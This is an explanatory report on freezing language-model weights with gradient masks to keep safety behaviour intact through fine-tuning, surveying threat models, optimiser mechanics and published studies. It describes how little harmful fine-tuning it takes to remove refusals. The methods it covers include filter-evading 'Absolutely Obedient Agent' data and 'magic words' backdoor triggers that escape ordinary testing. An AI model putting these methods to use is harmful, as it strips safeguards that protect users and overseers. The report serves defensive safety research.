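# Freezing Model Weights with Gradient Masks: How It Works and How Well It Resists Attackers

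## What is a gradient mask meant to protect, and against whom?

A gradient mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight or group of weights in a neural network. During training, the software multiplies each weight's update by its mask value, so a weight marked 1 can change and a weight marked 0 stays the same. AI developers have proposed such masks to preserve a language model's safety behaviour, or a block on some dangerous use, while other people train the model further for their own purposes. How much protection a mask gives depends heavily on who runs the training.

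### Training, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the numbers, billions of them in most current models, that determine those probabilities. Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which for each token in the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 1% adds 4.6. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training software computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

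Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change Δθ to the existing weights θ:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here m is the number of examples, s is the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), u is the user's message and a is the answer that the trainer wants. The formula is the same whether the answers are good or bad, so a hospital's discharge letters and fraud scripts go through the same procedure. A gradient mask adds the restriction that the entries of Δθ for frozen weights must be zero, so training has to reach a low loss by changing only the writable weights.

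Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. A cheaper alternative is to train an adapter, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small set of new weights beside them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-16 adapter has two thin matrices with about 131,000 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The model then uses the original matrix plus the product of the two thin ones. Google's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends LoRA because it costs less and needs less data, but notes that full fine-tuning can achieve higher quality.

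An adapter can change a model's behavior even when the original weights are frozen, because the model computes with the sum of those weights and the adapter's. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that ten to a hundred harmful examples can remove a model's refusals through an adapter, just as they can through full access to the weights. Freezing a layer therefore has to include keeping adapters out of it.

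### What safety training adds, and how little removes it

A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy as supervised fine-tuning on good answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's judgements of its answers. This teaches the model, among other things, to decline harmful requests. Researchers track this with a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, or an attack success rate, the share that the study's scorer judges the model not to have declined.

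Safety training may change a model less deeply than the effort behind it suggests. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using only a model's internal activations. The classifier scored 0.907 to 0.944 on three base models that had never had safety training and 0.946 to 0.976 on their safety-trained versions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So most of the information needed to recognise a harmful request was there before safety training, and much of what the training adds seems to be the habit of refusing such requests.

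Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning that removes this habit or teaches the model a forbidden task. In the best-known demonstration, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo for five passes over ten examples of harmful instructions with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories prohibited by the developers' usage policies, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. On Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public, the ten-example attack took five gradient steps and raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%.

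Those models are from 2023, but later ones have done no better. Lee and colleagues attacked six newer open models, using a hundred harmful examples on each and freezing no weights, and the refusal rate fell from above 90% to 6% or less on all six.

### The case for freezing

A company that offers fine-tuning can take more obvious precautions than freezing weights, such as screening the training data and testing the finished model before handing it over.

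Screening fine-tuning data failed badly when Qi and colleagues tested it. OpenAI's 2023 filter flagged none of their hundred harmful examples. A stricter filter would have caught many more, since their GPT-4 judge gave all hundred the worst score. But they also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, in which the model takes on the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carries out innocent requests. None of the filters they tried, including GPT-4, flagged these. After ten passes of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst score to 87.3% of the harmful test instructions, up from zero.

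Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a hundred harmful examples that each contained three "magic words", mixed with a hundred examples of proper refusals. The resulting model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% when they appended the magic words to the same instructions.

Freezing is attractive because it does not require the provider to recognise hostile data or guess a trigger phrase. The reasoning is that if the weights that carry a behaviour cannot change, the behaviour should survive whatever the customer uploads. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has made freezing seem practical. Lee and colleagues cite work that traces refusal to a single direction in the model's activations, and other work that locates the ability to recognise malicious requests in a contiguous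 band of middle layers. They observe that each such finding suggests the same defence, protecting the location it identifies.

This reasoning assumes that if a behaviour is located in some set of weights, freezing those weights will preserve it. That does not follow, because fine-tuning can still change the writable weights before them, which alters their inputs, and the writable weights after them, which alters how their outputs are used. Freezing also limits fine-tuning, since frozen weights cannot be trained for the customer's legitimate task. A mask that covered the whole model would be perfectly safe, but it would make fine-tuning pointless.

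### Three threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Most of the disagreement about gradient masks goes away once it is clear who chooses the data, who sets the mask and who holds the weights.

| Threat model | Who chooses the data | Who sets the mask | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | The customer, with no hostile aim; some harmful examples may slip in | The provider, or the customer acting in good faith | The provider or the customer |
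| Hostile customer | The customer, in order to remove the safeguards | The provider | The provider |
| Weight holder | The attacker | The attacker, who can discard it | The attacker |

An honest customer wants a model that does some job well and stays safe. Fine-tuning can make a model unsafe even when the data contains nothing harmful. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of worst-scoring answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Accidental contamination makes matters worse, and the number of harmful examples matters. A dataset that is 5% harmful contains five such examples if it has 100 in total, but 500 if it has 10,000. Because an honest customer has no reason to tamper with a mask, the mask only has to withstand accidents, and it makes little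 difference whether the provider applies it or the customer does so on a downloaded model.

**The hostile customer** chooses the data in order to break the safeguards, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. This is classic hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads a file and gets access to the tuned model but not a copy of it. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues on OpenAI's service, the only training setting the customer could control was the number of passes over the data. The provider can impose a mask and be sure that it stays on, but cannot keep the customer from learning about it. A serious test therefore needs an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

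The number of people who could be hostile customers of a closed model is changing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft still offers reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers, on OpenAI's o4-mini, and on GPT-5 by invitation. Google lets customers tune its closed Gemini models, with a choice of four adapter sizes.

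"Hosted" also covers services where the provider gives up much of its control. One example is Tinker, a training service from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer supplies the data, writes the training loop, the loss and the rewards, and calls functions that compute gradients and update weights on the company's machines. Because the updates run on its machines, the provider could in principle apply a mask to them. But the customer can shape the loss as well as the data, which allows much more freedom than customers of OpenAI's service had in 2023.

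**The weight holder** has the model's weights and trains it using hardware, data, a loss and software of their choice. Anyone can become a weight holder by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for others to use and change. A thief who copied a closed model would be in the same position. A mask is a setting in the training software, so the original developer can recommend one but can't make the weight holder use it.

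A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can also end up in this position. Crusoe, a cloud computing company, announced a service in July 2026 that fine-tunes models on its own machines and then lets customers download the tuned weights, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). If such a provider applied a mask, it would hold only for that run, and the customer could train the downloaded weights again without it. This would matter little in Crusoe's case, because the service starts from open-weight models that a hostile customer could have downloaded anyway. A provider that returned the tuned weights of a closed model would give up much more protection.

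### An older meaning of "gradient masking"

Most search results for "gradient masking" concern a different subject, defences against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers commonly find the alteration by keeping the weights fixed and following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input's pixels, whereas training follows the gradient with respect to the weights. In that literature, gradient masking means that a defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step with no derivative.

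In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine such defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reported that hidden gradients were still often the main source of apparent robustness in randomised defences, and that the usual list of warning signs could not reliably detect them.

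With a mask of zeros and ones, the training software can still compute the full gradient, and it discards the part that belongs to frozen weights. The mask hides nothing, so the failures of 2018 are not evidence that freezing fails. Lee and colleagues, who call freezing "gradient masking", cite Athalye and colleagues for a different reason, as a precedent for defences that looked sound until someone who knew how they worked attacked them.

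## How does a mask stop a weight from changing?

A mask acts at one point in each training step, after the software computes the gradient and before it changes any weights. The rest of the step is ordinary training, and it is usually the cause when a frozen weight changes anyway.

### One training step

PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for a widely used training library, goes through a step in order. In the forward pass, the model computes a prediction from the input, using all of its weights. The software then compares the prediction with the wanted answer to get the loss. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, it works back from the loss through the layers, applying the chain rule, and stores each weight's gradient beside it. Last comes the optimiser, the routine that reads the stored gradients and changes the weights. A mask goes in just before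 the optimiser, where the software multiplies each stored gradient by 0 or 1. With the simplest optimiser, plain gradient descent, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot g)$$

where θ is the list of weights, g is the gradient, m is the mask, η is the learning rate (a small number that sets the size of the step) and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For a frozen weight the software subtracts zero, however many steps follow.

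Papers differ on which mask value means frozen. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 for trainable weights, as this report does. *FreezeAsGuard* (Huang, Wang and Gao, 2024), a proposal to limit the misuse of image generators, uses 1 for frozen weights.

A network with four weights is small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x, two neurons in the middle and one output. Weights a and b connect the input to the neurons, and weights c and d connect the neurons to the output, so the output is

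$$y = c\,(a x) + d\,(b x)$$

Let a = 0.5, b = −1, c = 3, d = 1 and x = 2. The neurons then have the values 1 and −2, and the output is 3 − 2 = 1. If the target output is 2, the error is 1 − 2 = −1. The loss in this example is half the squared error, or 0.5, because that is easier to differentiate by hand than the logarithm that language models use. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a is the error times c times x, or −1 × 3 × 2 = −6. The derivative with respect to c is the error times the first neuron's value, or −1 × 1 = −1. The mask freezes c and d, and the learning rate is 0.01.

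| Weight | Before | Gradient | Mask | After, with the mask | After, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −6 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| b | −1 | −2 | 1 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| c | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3.01 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |

With the mask, the output rises to 1.40 and the loss falls to 0.18. Without it, the output would be 1.45 and the loss 0.15, so the mask slows learning a little but doesn't stop it. The output changes even though both weights that feed it directly are frozen, because the neuron values they multiply have changed. The gradient for a is as large as −6 only because c is 3. The software carries the error back through the frozen weights to reach the writable ones, so a frozen weight is used in both the forward and backward passes and affects how the others change.

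### Coarse and fine masks

A mask entry that covers a group of weights usually covers a neuron (in a language model, one row of a weight matrix), a tensor (an array that the software handles as a unit, normally a whole matrix) or a layer, which contains several tensors. Wang and colleagues trained a model with the same design as TinyLlama, a small open language model with 1.1 billion weights in 22 layers. The approximate numbers for that design are as follows.

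| Grain | Weights under one mask entry | Entries in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | 1 | 1.1 billion |
| Neuron | 2,048 or 5,632 | about 400,000 |
| Tensor | up to 11.5 million within a layer | about 200 |
| Layer | 44 million | 22 |

A finer mask can freeze some weights in a matrix and leave others trainable, which matters if safety behaviour and useful skills share matrices. Wang and colleagues mask single weights, while Huang and colleagues freeze whole tensors, of which the image generators they consider have at least 686. How fine the mask is also determines how the software can carry out the freeze, and therefore what computing resources the freeze uses or saves.

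The usual way to freeze a whole tensor or layer in PyTorch is to set its `requires_grad` flag to False, so that the backward pass computes no gradient for it. The flag can't freeze only part of a tensor. A thread on PyTorch's forum, *Set a portion of a tensor to have requires_grad=False*, gives three ways to do that: set the gradients of the frozen part to zero, restore the old values after each update, or build the tensor out of smaller ones that each have their own flag. The first is the same as multiplying the gradient by a mask.

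Only the flag saves much memory. Adam and its variants, the optimisers most often used for language models, keep two running averages for every weight they train, so each writable weight requires storing four numbers: its value, its gradient and the two averages. At four bytes per number, a matrix of 11.5 million weights takes up about 185 MB during training. With the flag off, it takes up 46 MB, because only the values are stored. Multiplying the gradient by zeros saves none of this memory in an ordinary implementation, because the software still computes the full gradient, keeps running averages for the frozen weights, and has to store the mask as well. Someone could write an optimiser that keeps averages only for the writable entries, but the standard ones store them for the entire tensor.

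The time saved depends on where the frozen layers are. For each weight matrix, the backward pass calculates one gradient for the weights and another for the layer's input, which it passes back to earlier layers. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass through the same matrix. Freezing a matrix removes the first calculation, which is about a third of the forward and backward work for that matrix. The second is still necessary if any weight further back is writable, as it was for c and d in the worked example. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* states that the library never runs the backward computation through a part of the network where nothing requires a gradient. So freezing the first ten layers of a model lets the backward pass stop early, but freezing only the last ten does not.

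When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on a single A6000 graphics card, freezing some of its tensors cut total memory use by 22% to 48% and running time by 13% to 21%, compared with freezing none. They rely on these savings to persuade users to keep the freeze, an incentive that a mask over single weights doesn't provide.

### How a "frozen" weight can still move

The guarantee that a masked weight stays put holds for plain gradient descent. Few people train language models that way. AdamW, a variant of Adam, does several things at each step, and PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* sets them out in its documentation. With u for the running average of the gradient, often called momentum, and v for the running average of its square, the update is

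$$
\begin{aligned}
\theta &\leftarrow \theta - \eta\lambda\theta \\
u &\leftarrow \beta_1 u + (1-\beta_1)\,g \\
v &\leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2 \\
\theta &\leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat u}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}
\end{aligned}
$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A mask that multiplies the gradient changes only g, and two of these four lines can still move a weight whose g is zero.

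The first line is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to discourage large values. It doesn't contain g, so the mask has no effect on it. With a learning rate η of 0.0001 and a decay λ of 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.00001. After 10,000 steps, a masked weight is at 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%, of its original value. PyTorch's default learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 0.01 have the same product, so they shrink the weight by the same amount. A run of 500 steps would shrink it by only 0.5%, and a learning rate that falls during the run would shrink it less. Shrinking a whole matrix by 10% may not change the model's behaviour much, but the weights are no longer the ones the developer tested.

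Other optimisers shrink frozen weights at different rates. In MosaicML's *DecoupledAdamW*, the learning rate does not scale the decay, so each update multiplies every weight by one minus the decay value. The documentation advises much smaller decay values for this reason. Someone who kept the value of 0.1 from PyTorch's version would leave a frozen weight with 35% of its value after ten steps. The original Adam also shrinks frozen weights faster than AdamW does. It adds the decay term to the gradient after the mask has been applied, then divides the result by the gradient's typical size. For a masked weight, the decay term is the entire gradient, so even a tiny decay term moves the weight towards zero at close to the full learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight of 0.02 would lose most of its value within a few hundred steps.

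Momentum can also move a masked weight. If the mask is in place from the first step, u starts at zero and stays there. If someone switches the mask on during a run, u still holds an average of earlier gradients, and with the usual β₁ of 0.9 it loses only a tenth of its value at each step. The weight therefore keeps moving in its old direction for a few dozen steps. The total drift is about nine times the last ordinary step, or around 0.001 at a learning rate of 0.0001. This is a much smaller problem than weight decay in a long run because the drift fades without intervention.

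ptrblck, a contributor to PyTorch's forum, posted a short run that demonstrates the effect, in the thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*. The model has a single weight, and the learning rate is 1 to make the movement easy to see. After two ordinary-sized steps, ptrblck set the stored gradient to zero, and Adam still moved the weight from −2.6148 to −3.1908. The requires_grad flag was already off at that point. It made no difference, because the optimiser acts on whatever gradient is stored beside the weight and ignores the flag. When ptrblck deleted the stored gradient instead of setting it to zero, the next step left the weight at −3.1908.

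According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, the optimiser takes a step when the gradient is 0 but skips the step when there is no gradient. A skipped step applies no decay or momentum, so turning off the flag and deleting any leftover gradient freezes a whole tensor. A more explicit method, recommended in the forum thread, is to give the optimiser only the trainable tensors, so that it never handles the frozen ones.

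Neither method works for part of a tensor, since the writable part needs the step. There the safest course is to apply the mask to the result of the update as well as to the gradient. If θ₀ is the original tensor and θ′ is what the optimiser produced, the software keeps

$$\theta \leftarrow m \odot \theta' + (1-m) \odot \theta_0$$

At the end of each step, the training code resets every frozen entry to its original value, whatever the optimiser did to it. Saving the original values takes some memory, but the method works with any optimiser. It also makes the freeze easy to check, because a provider can compare the frozen entries with the saved copy at the end of the run, and the two should match bit for bit.

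### Adapters and other additions

That comparison cannot detect an adapter. With W for the stored matrix and B and A for the adapter's two thin matrices, take an example with two rows, two columns and an adapter of rank 1:

$$
W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad
B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad
A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad
W+BA=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1\\3&4\end{pmatrix}
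$$

No entry in the stored W has changed, but the model now multiplies its inputs by a matrix whose first row is 1.5 and 1 instead of 1 and 2. A mask that lists only the original weights has no entries for A and B, which were added later. The developer therefore also needs a rule for which matrices may take an adapter.

For a mask over single weights, that rule is not enough. In the example, B has a zero that confines the change to one row, but a trained adapter will normally have no exact zeros, so its product changes every entry of the matrix. To respect the mask, the model would have to use W + m ⊙ (BA), which sets the frozen entries of the product to zero. The software would then need to compute the full product, which is as large as W, whereas an ordinary adapter needs only two quick multiplications by thin matrices, so the adapter would lose part of the efficiency that makes adapters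 attractive.

Other additions raise the same difficulty. PyTorch's tutorial freezes every weight in an image classifier and then replaces the last layer with a new one, which is trainable by default. This suits the tutorial, where the new layer is supposed to learn new categories. For a safety freeze, a list of frozen tensors is incomplete unless it comes with a list of permitted additions and a rule forbidding all others.

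### The origin in continual learning

Freezing weights to protect a skill began in continual learning, the study of how one network can learn several tasks in turn. A network fine-tuned on a second task tends to forget the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One early remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Another, Learning without Forgetting, penalises changes in the network's responses for earlier tasks. Both only discourage change, so a large enough gradient from the new task can outweigh the penalty.

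Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, replaced the penalty with a hard freeze. They started with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. In every layer, they zeroed the half of the weights closest to zero, then retrained the other half to recover the lost accuracy. They permanently froze the retrained weights, about 67 million, and trained the zeroed half on a second task, such as telling apart 200 kinds of birds. They then zeroed three quarters of the newly trained weights, retrained the rest, and froze those too. They used the remaining zeroed weights for a third task and then a fourth.

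They also froze the biases (constants added to each neuron's sum) and everything in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale values inside some image networks. A mask over weights could easily miss these parts. Batch normalisation layers also keep running averages of the data, which they update during the forward pass without using gradients, so a gradient mask cannot stop those averages from changing.

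Freezing alone would not have preserved the first task, because weights trained later would still have affected its output. So when Mallya and Lazebnik ran the network on an earlier task, they applied a second mask to the weights themselves, setting those trained for later tasks to zero. After they added three tasks, the weights used for ImageNet were identical to those used before. ImageNet error rose from 28.4% to 29.3% in the initial pruning and then did not change. Under Learning without Forgetting, the error rose to 39.2%.

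Exact preservation left fewer free weights for each new task, so the error on a set of car models grew from 16.0% when the cars were the first task added to 19.9% when they were the third. The user also had to specify the task, and the network could do only one at a time. Mallya and Lazebnik tried to let it do all tasks together by freezing whole filters, which are the image network's equivalent of neurons, and cutting the connections from new filters to old ones. This worked, but the researchers could free only about 30% of the filters before accuracy on ImageNet suffered badly, and most of those were in the final layers. With one task added, the error on birds was 35.7%, compared with 24.2% for the method that worked on single weights.

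Safety proposals mostly use the first mask and omit the second, so a fine-tuned language model uses all its weights, old and new, on every prompt. A developer could copy PackNet in full and run only the original weights on harmful requests, but something would first have to recognise those requests, and freezing was appealing because it seemed to make that unnecessary. Another difference is that PackNet's free weights started at zero, and the network had been retrained to work without them. A language model's writable weights are already in use when fine-tuning starts, and its safety behaviour may depend on them as much as on the frozen ones.

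### Where the mask is kept

PackNet's masks were separate data that had to be distributed with the network, adding about 17 MB to a 537 MB model for one extra task and 34 MB for three. A weights file without such masks contains only the tensors' names and values, so nothing in it marks a value as frozen. The requires_grad flag, the list of tensors given to the optimiser and the rule about adapters are all settings in the training program. Wang and colleagues rely on this separation to publish a model's weights while keeping the mask secret. Huang and colleagues have to work around it by having the publisher include the freeze in its instructions for fine-tuning.

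The same is true of the network with four weights. The file saved after the masked step would contain 0.56, −0.98, 3 and 1. A different program that loaded it and took one more step without a mask on the same example would move c to 3.007 and d to 0.988.

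## Which weights are frozen, and does this preserve safety when the data are harmless?

A developer building a mask needs a rule for where to put the zeros. Researchers have proposed rules that freeze scattered single weights, whole layers, neurons, or directions that each combine many weights. The easiest test is an honest customer with harmless data, and even there the results differ a lot. Freezing two thirds of a model's weights made almost no difference to safety in one study, while freezing just over a quarter of the same model's layers prevented most of the damage in another.

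### Scattered single weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and its 13-billion-weight sibling for their importance to safety. They call single weights "neurons", which is not the usual meaning. Their score comes from SNIP, a method for choosing which weights to delete when shrinking a network:

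$$I(W_{ij}) = \operatorname*{average}_{x}\ \left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\,\right|$$

Here x is a harmful request paired with a refusal, and L(x) is the loss on that refusal. The weight times its gradient estimates how much setting the weight to zero would change the loss. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the weight shrinks, which is only roughly true. In the four-weight network worked through earlier, a and c score 3, while b and d score 2. These scores rank the weights correctly but are far from the true changes, since setting a or c to zero would raise the loss by 7.5 and setting b or d to zero would not change it.

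Wei's team averaged the score over 128 examples, each pairing a request from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions, with the model's own refusal. They then ranked the weights within each row of each matrix, so every row contributed the same share to the selection.

A high safety score does not mean that a weight serves only safety. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, and the weights it needs for that will score highly on almost any text. So the researchers computed a second score on ordinary Alpaca instructions and took a set difference:

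$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) - S^{\text{utility}}(p)$$

The first set holds the top q% of weights by safety score, and the second holds the top p% by utility (general ability) score. Subtracting the second from the first leaves weights that matter for refusals but less for general ability. With both cut-offs at 5%, about 2.4% of the weights remained, so roughly half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights. The overlap was larger in the attention parts of the layers, which move information between tokens, than in the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. The subtraction was meant to find weights whose deletion would break the model's refusals, and deleting the remaining weights did break them.

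For the freezing test, they used a simpler rule: freeze the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that also matter for general ability. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples, then gave it 100 AdvBench requests. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.

| Attack success after training on | Nothing frozen | 9.6% of all weights frozen | 19.2% frozen | 28.8% frozen | 48.1% frozen | 67.3% frozen |
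|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 53% | 52% | 40% | 38% | 34% | 23% |
| 50 examples | 91% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| 100 examples | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 89% |

The percentages look odd because they correspond to 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the weights in the matrices inside the model's layers, and those matrices hold 96.1% of all the model's weights.

Freezing clearly helped with ten examples. With a hundred, freezing almost half the model made no difference, and freezing two thirds improved the result by five requests out of a hundred, which could be due to chance. The ten-example result is also weak evidence for the scoring rule, because no control run froze 67% of the weights at random. A model that can change only a third of its weights may learn less from ten examples, whichever weights those are.

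Wei and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism, so the frozen weights stay the same but no longer determine how the model behaves. They cite earlier work in which training led GPT-2 to bypass the regions that produce toxic text without removing them. The results of the freezing test are consistent with this hypothesis, but they did not look for such pathways in that test.

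### Whole layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) used a two-stage search to find a continuous band of layers to freeze. They worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7b-chat and two smaller models, Google's gemma-2b-it and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct.

The first stage compares how a model represents harmless and harmful requests. The researchers put every request into the same template, so the last token was always the same and the model started with an identical vector (list of numbers) at that position. Any later difference in that vector had to come from the rest of the prompt. At each layer, they measured the angle between the vectors for two harmless requests and for a harmless and a harmful request, averaging over 500 random draws. The two angles were nearly equal in the early layers. Somewhere in the middle, the harmless–harmful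 angle began to grow faster than the other, and the gap between them levelled off a few layers later. The layers where the gap was growing are the first estimate of the "safety layers".

The second stage sets the boundaries more exactly. The researchers multiplied all the weights in a range of layers by a constant slightly above 1, which strengthens those layers' influence on the output, and counted refusals. They tested 721 harmless questions containing alarming verbs, similar to "How to kill the process", which a model inclined to refuse will turn down by mistake. Harmful requests were little use for comparing ranges because the models already refused nearly all of them. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered nine harmful requests whether the researchers strengthened layers 6 to 12 or layers 7 to 12.

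Llama-2-7b-chat refused 169 of these questions before any scaling. When the range started at layer 9, refusals peaked at 237 with layer 14 as the end. The researchers then kept the end at layer 14 and moved the start down. Refusals peaked at 297 with the start at layer 6 and fell to 189 when layer 5 was included, so they took layers 6 to 14 as the safety layers, nine of the model's 32. For Phi-3-mini, they used a constant below 1, looked for the fewest refusals instead of the most, and got layers 11 to 15.

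This procedure finds layers that make a model more inclined to refuse when strengthened, but they may not be the layers that recognise harm. In three base models without safety training, Li and colleagues saw no noticeable gap between the angles and concluded that such models cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But classifiers that Lee and colleagues trained on base models separated the two with scores above 0.9. Both observations can hold if the information lies in a direction that contributes little to the overall angle, since a trained classifier would detect it but the average angle would not show it. Wei and colleagues also trained a classifier on each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part) of Llama-2-7B-chat. About half of the 1,024 classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy, so recognition is spread over a large part of the model.

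Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) freezes the safety layers found by the search and trains everything else. The researchers tested it on three datasets of several thousand entries each, all built from general questions and answers. The first was ordinary. In the second, called implicit, every answer began "Sure, the answer is:". In the third, called backdoor, half the entries had that opening and a trigger phrase in the instruction, and the other half were ordinary. None contained harmful requests, but the second and third teach the model to start by agreeing. They are closer to the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" examples of Qi and colleagues than to data an honest customer would upload.

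The figures below are the share of the 520 AdvBench requests that each model answered. For comparison, the columns for scattered weights show results when the team froze the same share of the model as SPPFT does, but chose the weights by the method of Wei and colleagues.

| Model | Before | Ordinary data: nothing frozen | Scattered weights frozen | Safety layers frozen | Backdoor data: nothing frozen | Scattered weights frozen | Safety layers frozen |
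|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 44.4% | 43.7% | 9.6% | 52.5% | 51.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.4% | 10.6% | 12.7% | 2.9% | 60.6% | 59.4% | 5.6% |
| gemma-2b-it | 3.3% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 48.1% | 49.0% | 5.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 7.1% | 81.0% | 76.7% | 9.0% |

Freezing the safety layers prevented most of the damage in every row, while freezing scattered weights prevented almost none. The pattern was the same for the implicit data. GPT-4 also scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and after training on the implicit data, Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 3.26 with nothing frozen and 1.19 with the safety layers frozen. Some damage remained even with the safety layers frozen. After training on ordinary data this way, Phi-3-mini answered 37 of the 520 requests, up from 4 before training.

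Freezing the safety layers had little effect on task performance. The team used an overlap score called ROUGE-L to measure how closely the models' answers to 500 held-out questions matched the reference answers. After training on ordinary data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.285 with its safety layers frozen and 0.277 without freezing, while Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.248 with freezing and 0.270 without. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also changed little.

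Li and colleagues also froze bands of layers elsewhere in each network and report that this did not preserve safety. A control that freezes the same number of layers is called a matched freeze, and it separates the effect of which layers are frozen from the effect of training less of the model. The scattered-weight experiment did not include a matched freeze.

To test contaminated data, the researchers added 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. With 50, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 26.0% of the AdvBench requests when nothing was frozen and 7.9% under SPPFT. With 200, the figures were 93.5% and 68.3%. Under SPPFT, Phi-3-mini answered 8.1% with 50 harmful examples and 78.8% with 200. SPPFT therefore kept the rate low when contamination was light, but not when it was heavier. A 2026 re-test of SPPFT used hostile data.

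### Neurons and channels

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the right units for safety are neurons and input channels. These are the rows and columns of a weight matrix, so they are larger than a single weight but smaller than a whole layer.

They observe that a model able to carry out a harmful request must already have the knowledge and reasoning to do so. They hypothesize that safety training therefore only has to teach the model whether to fulfil or refuse a request, and give it a few stock refusals. If safety is little more than a yes-or-no decision, they reason, a small part of the model might be enough to make that decision.

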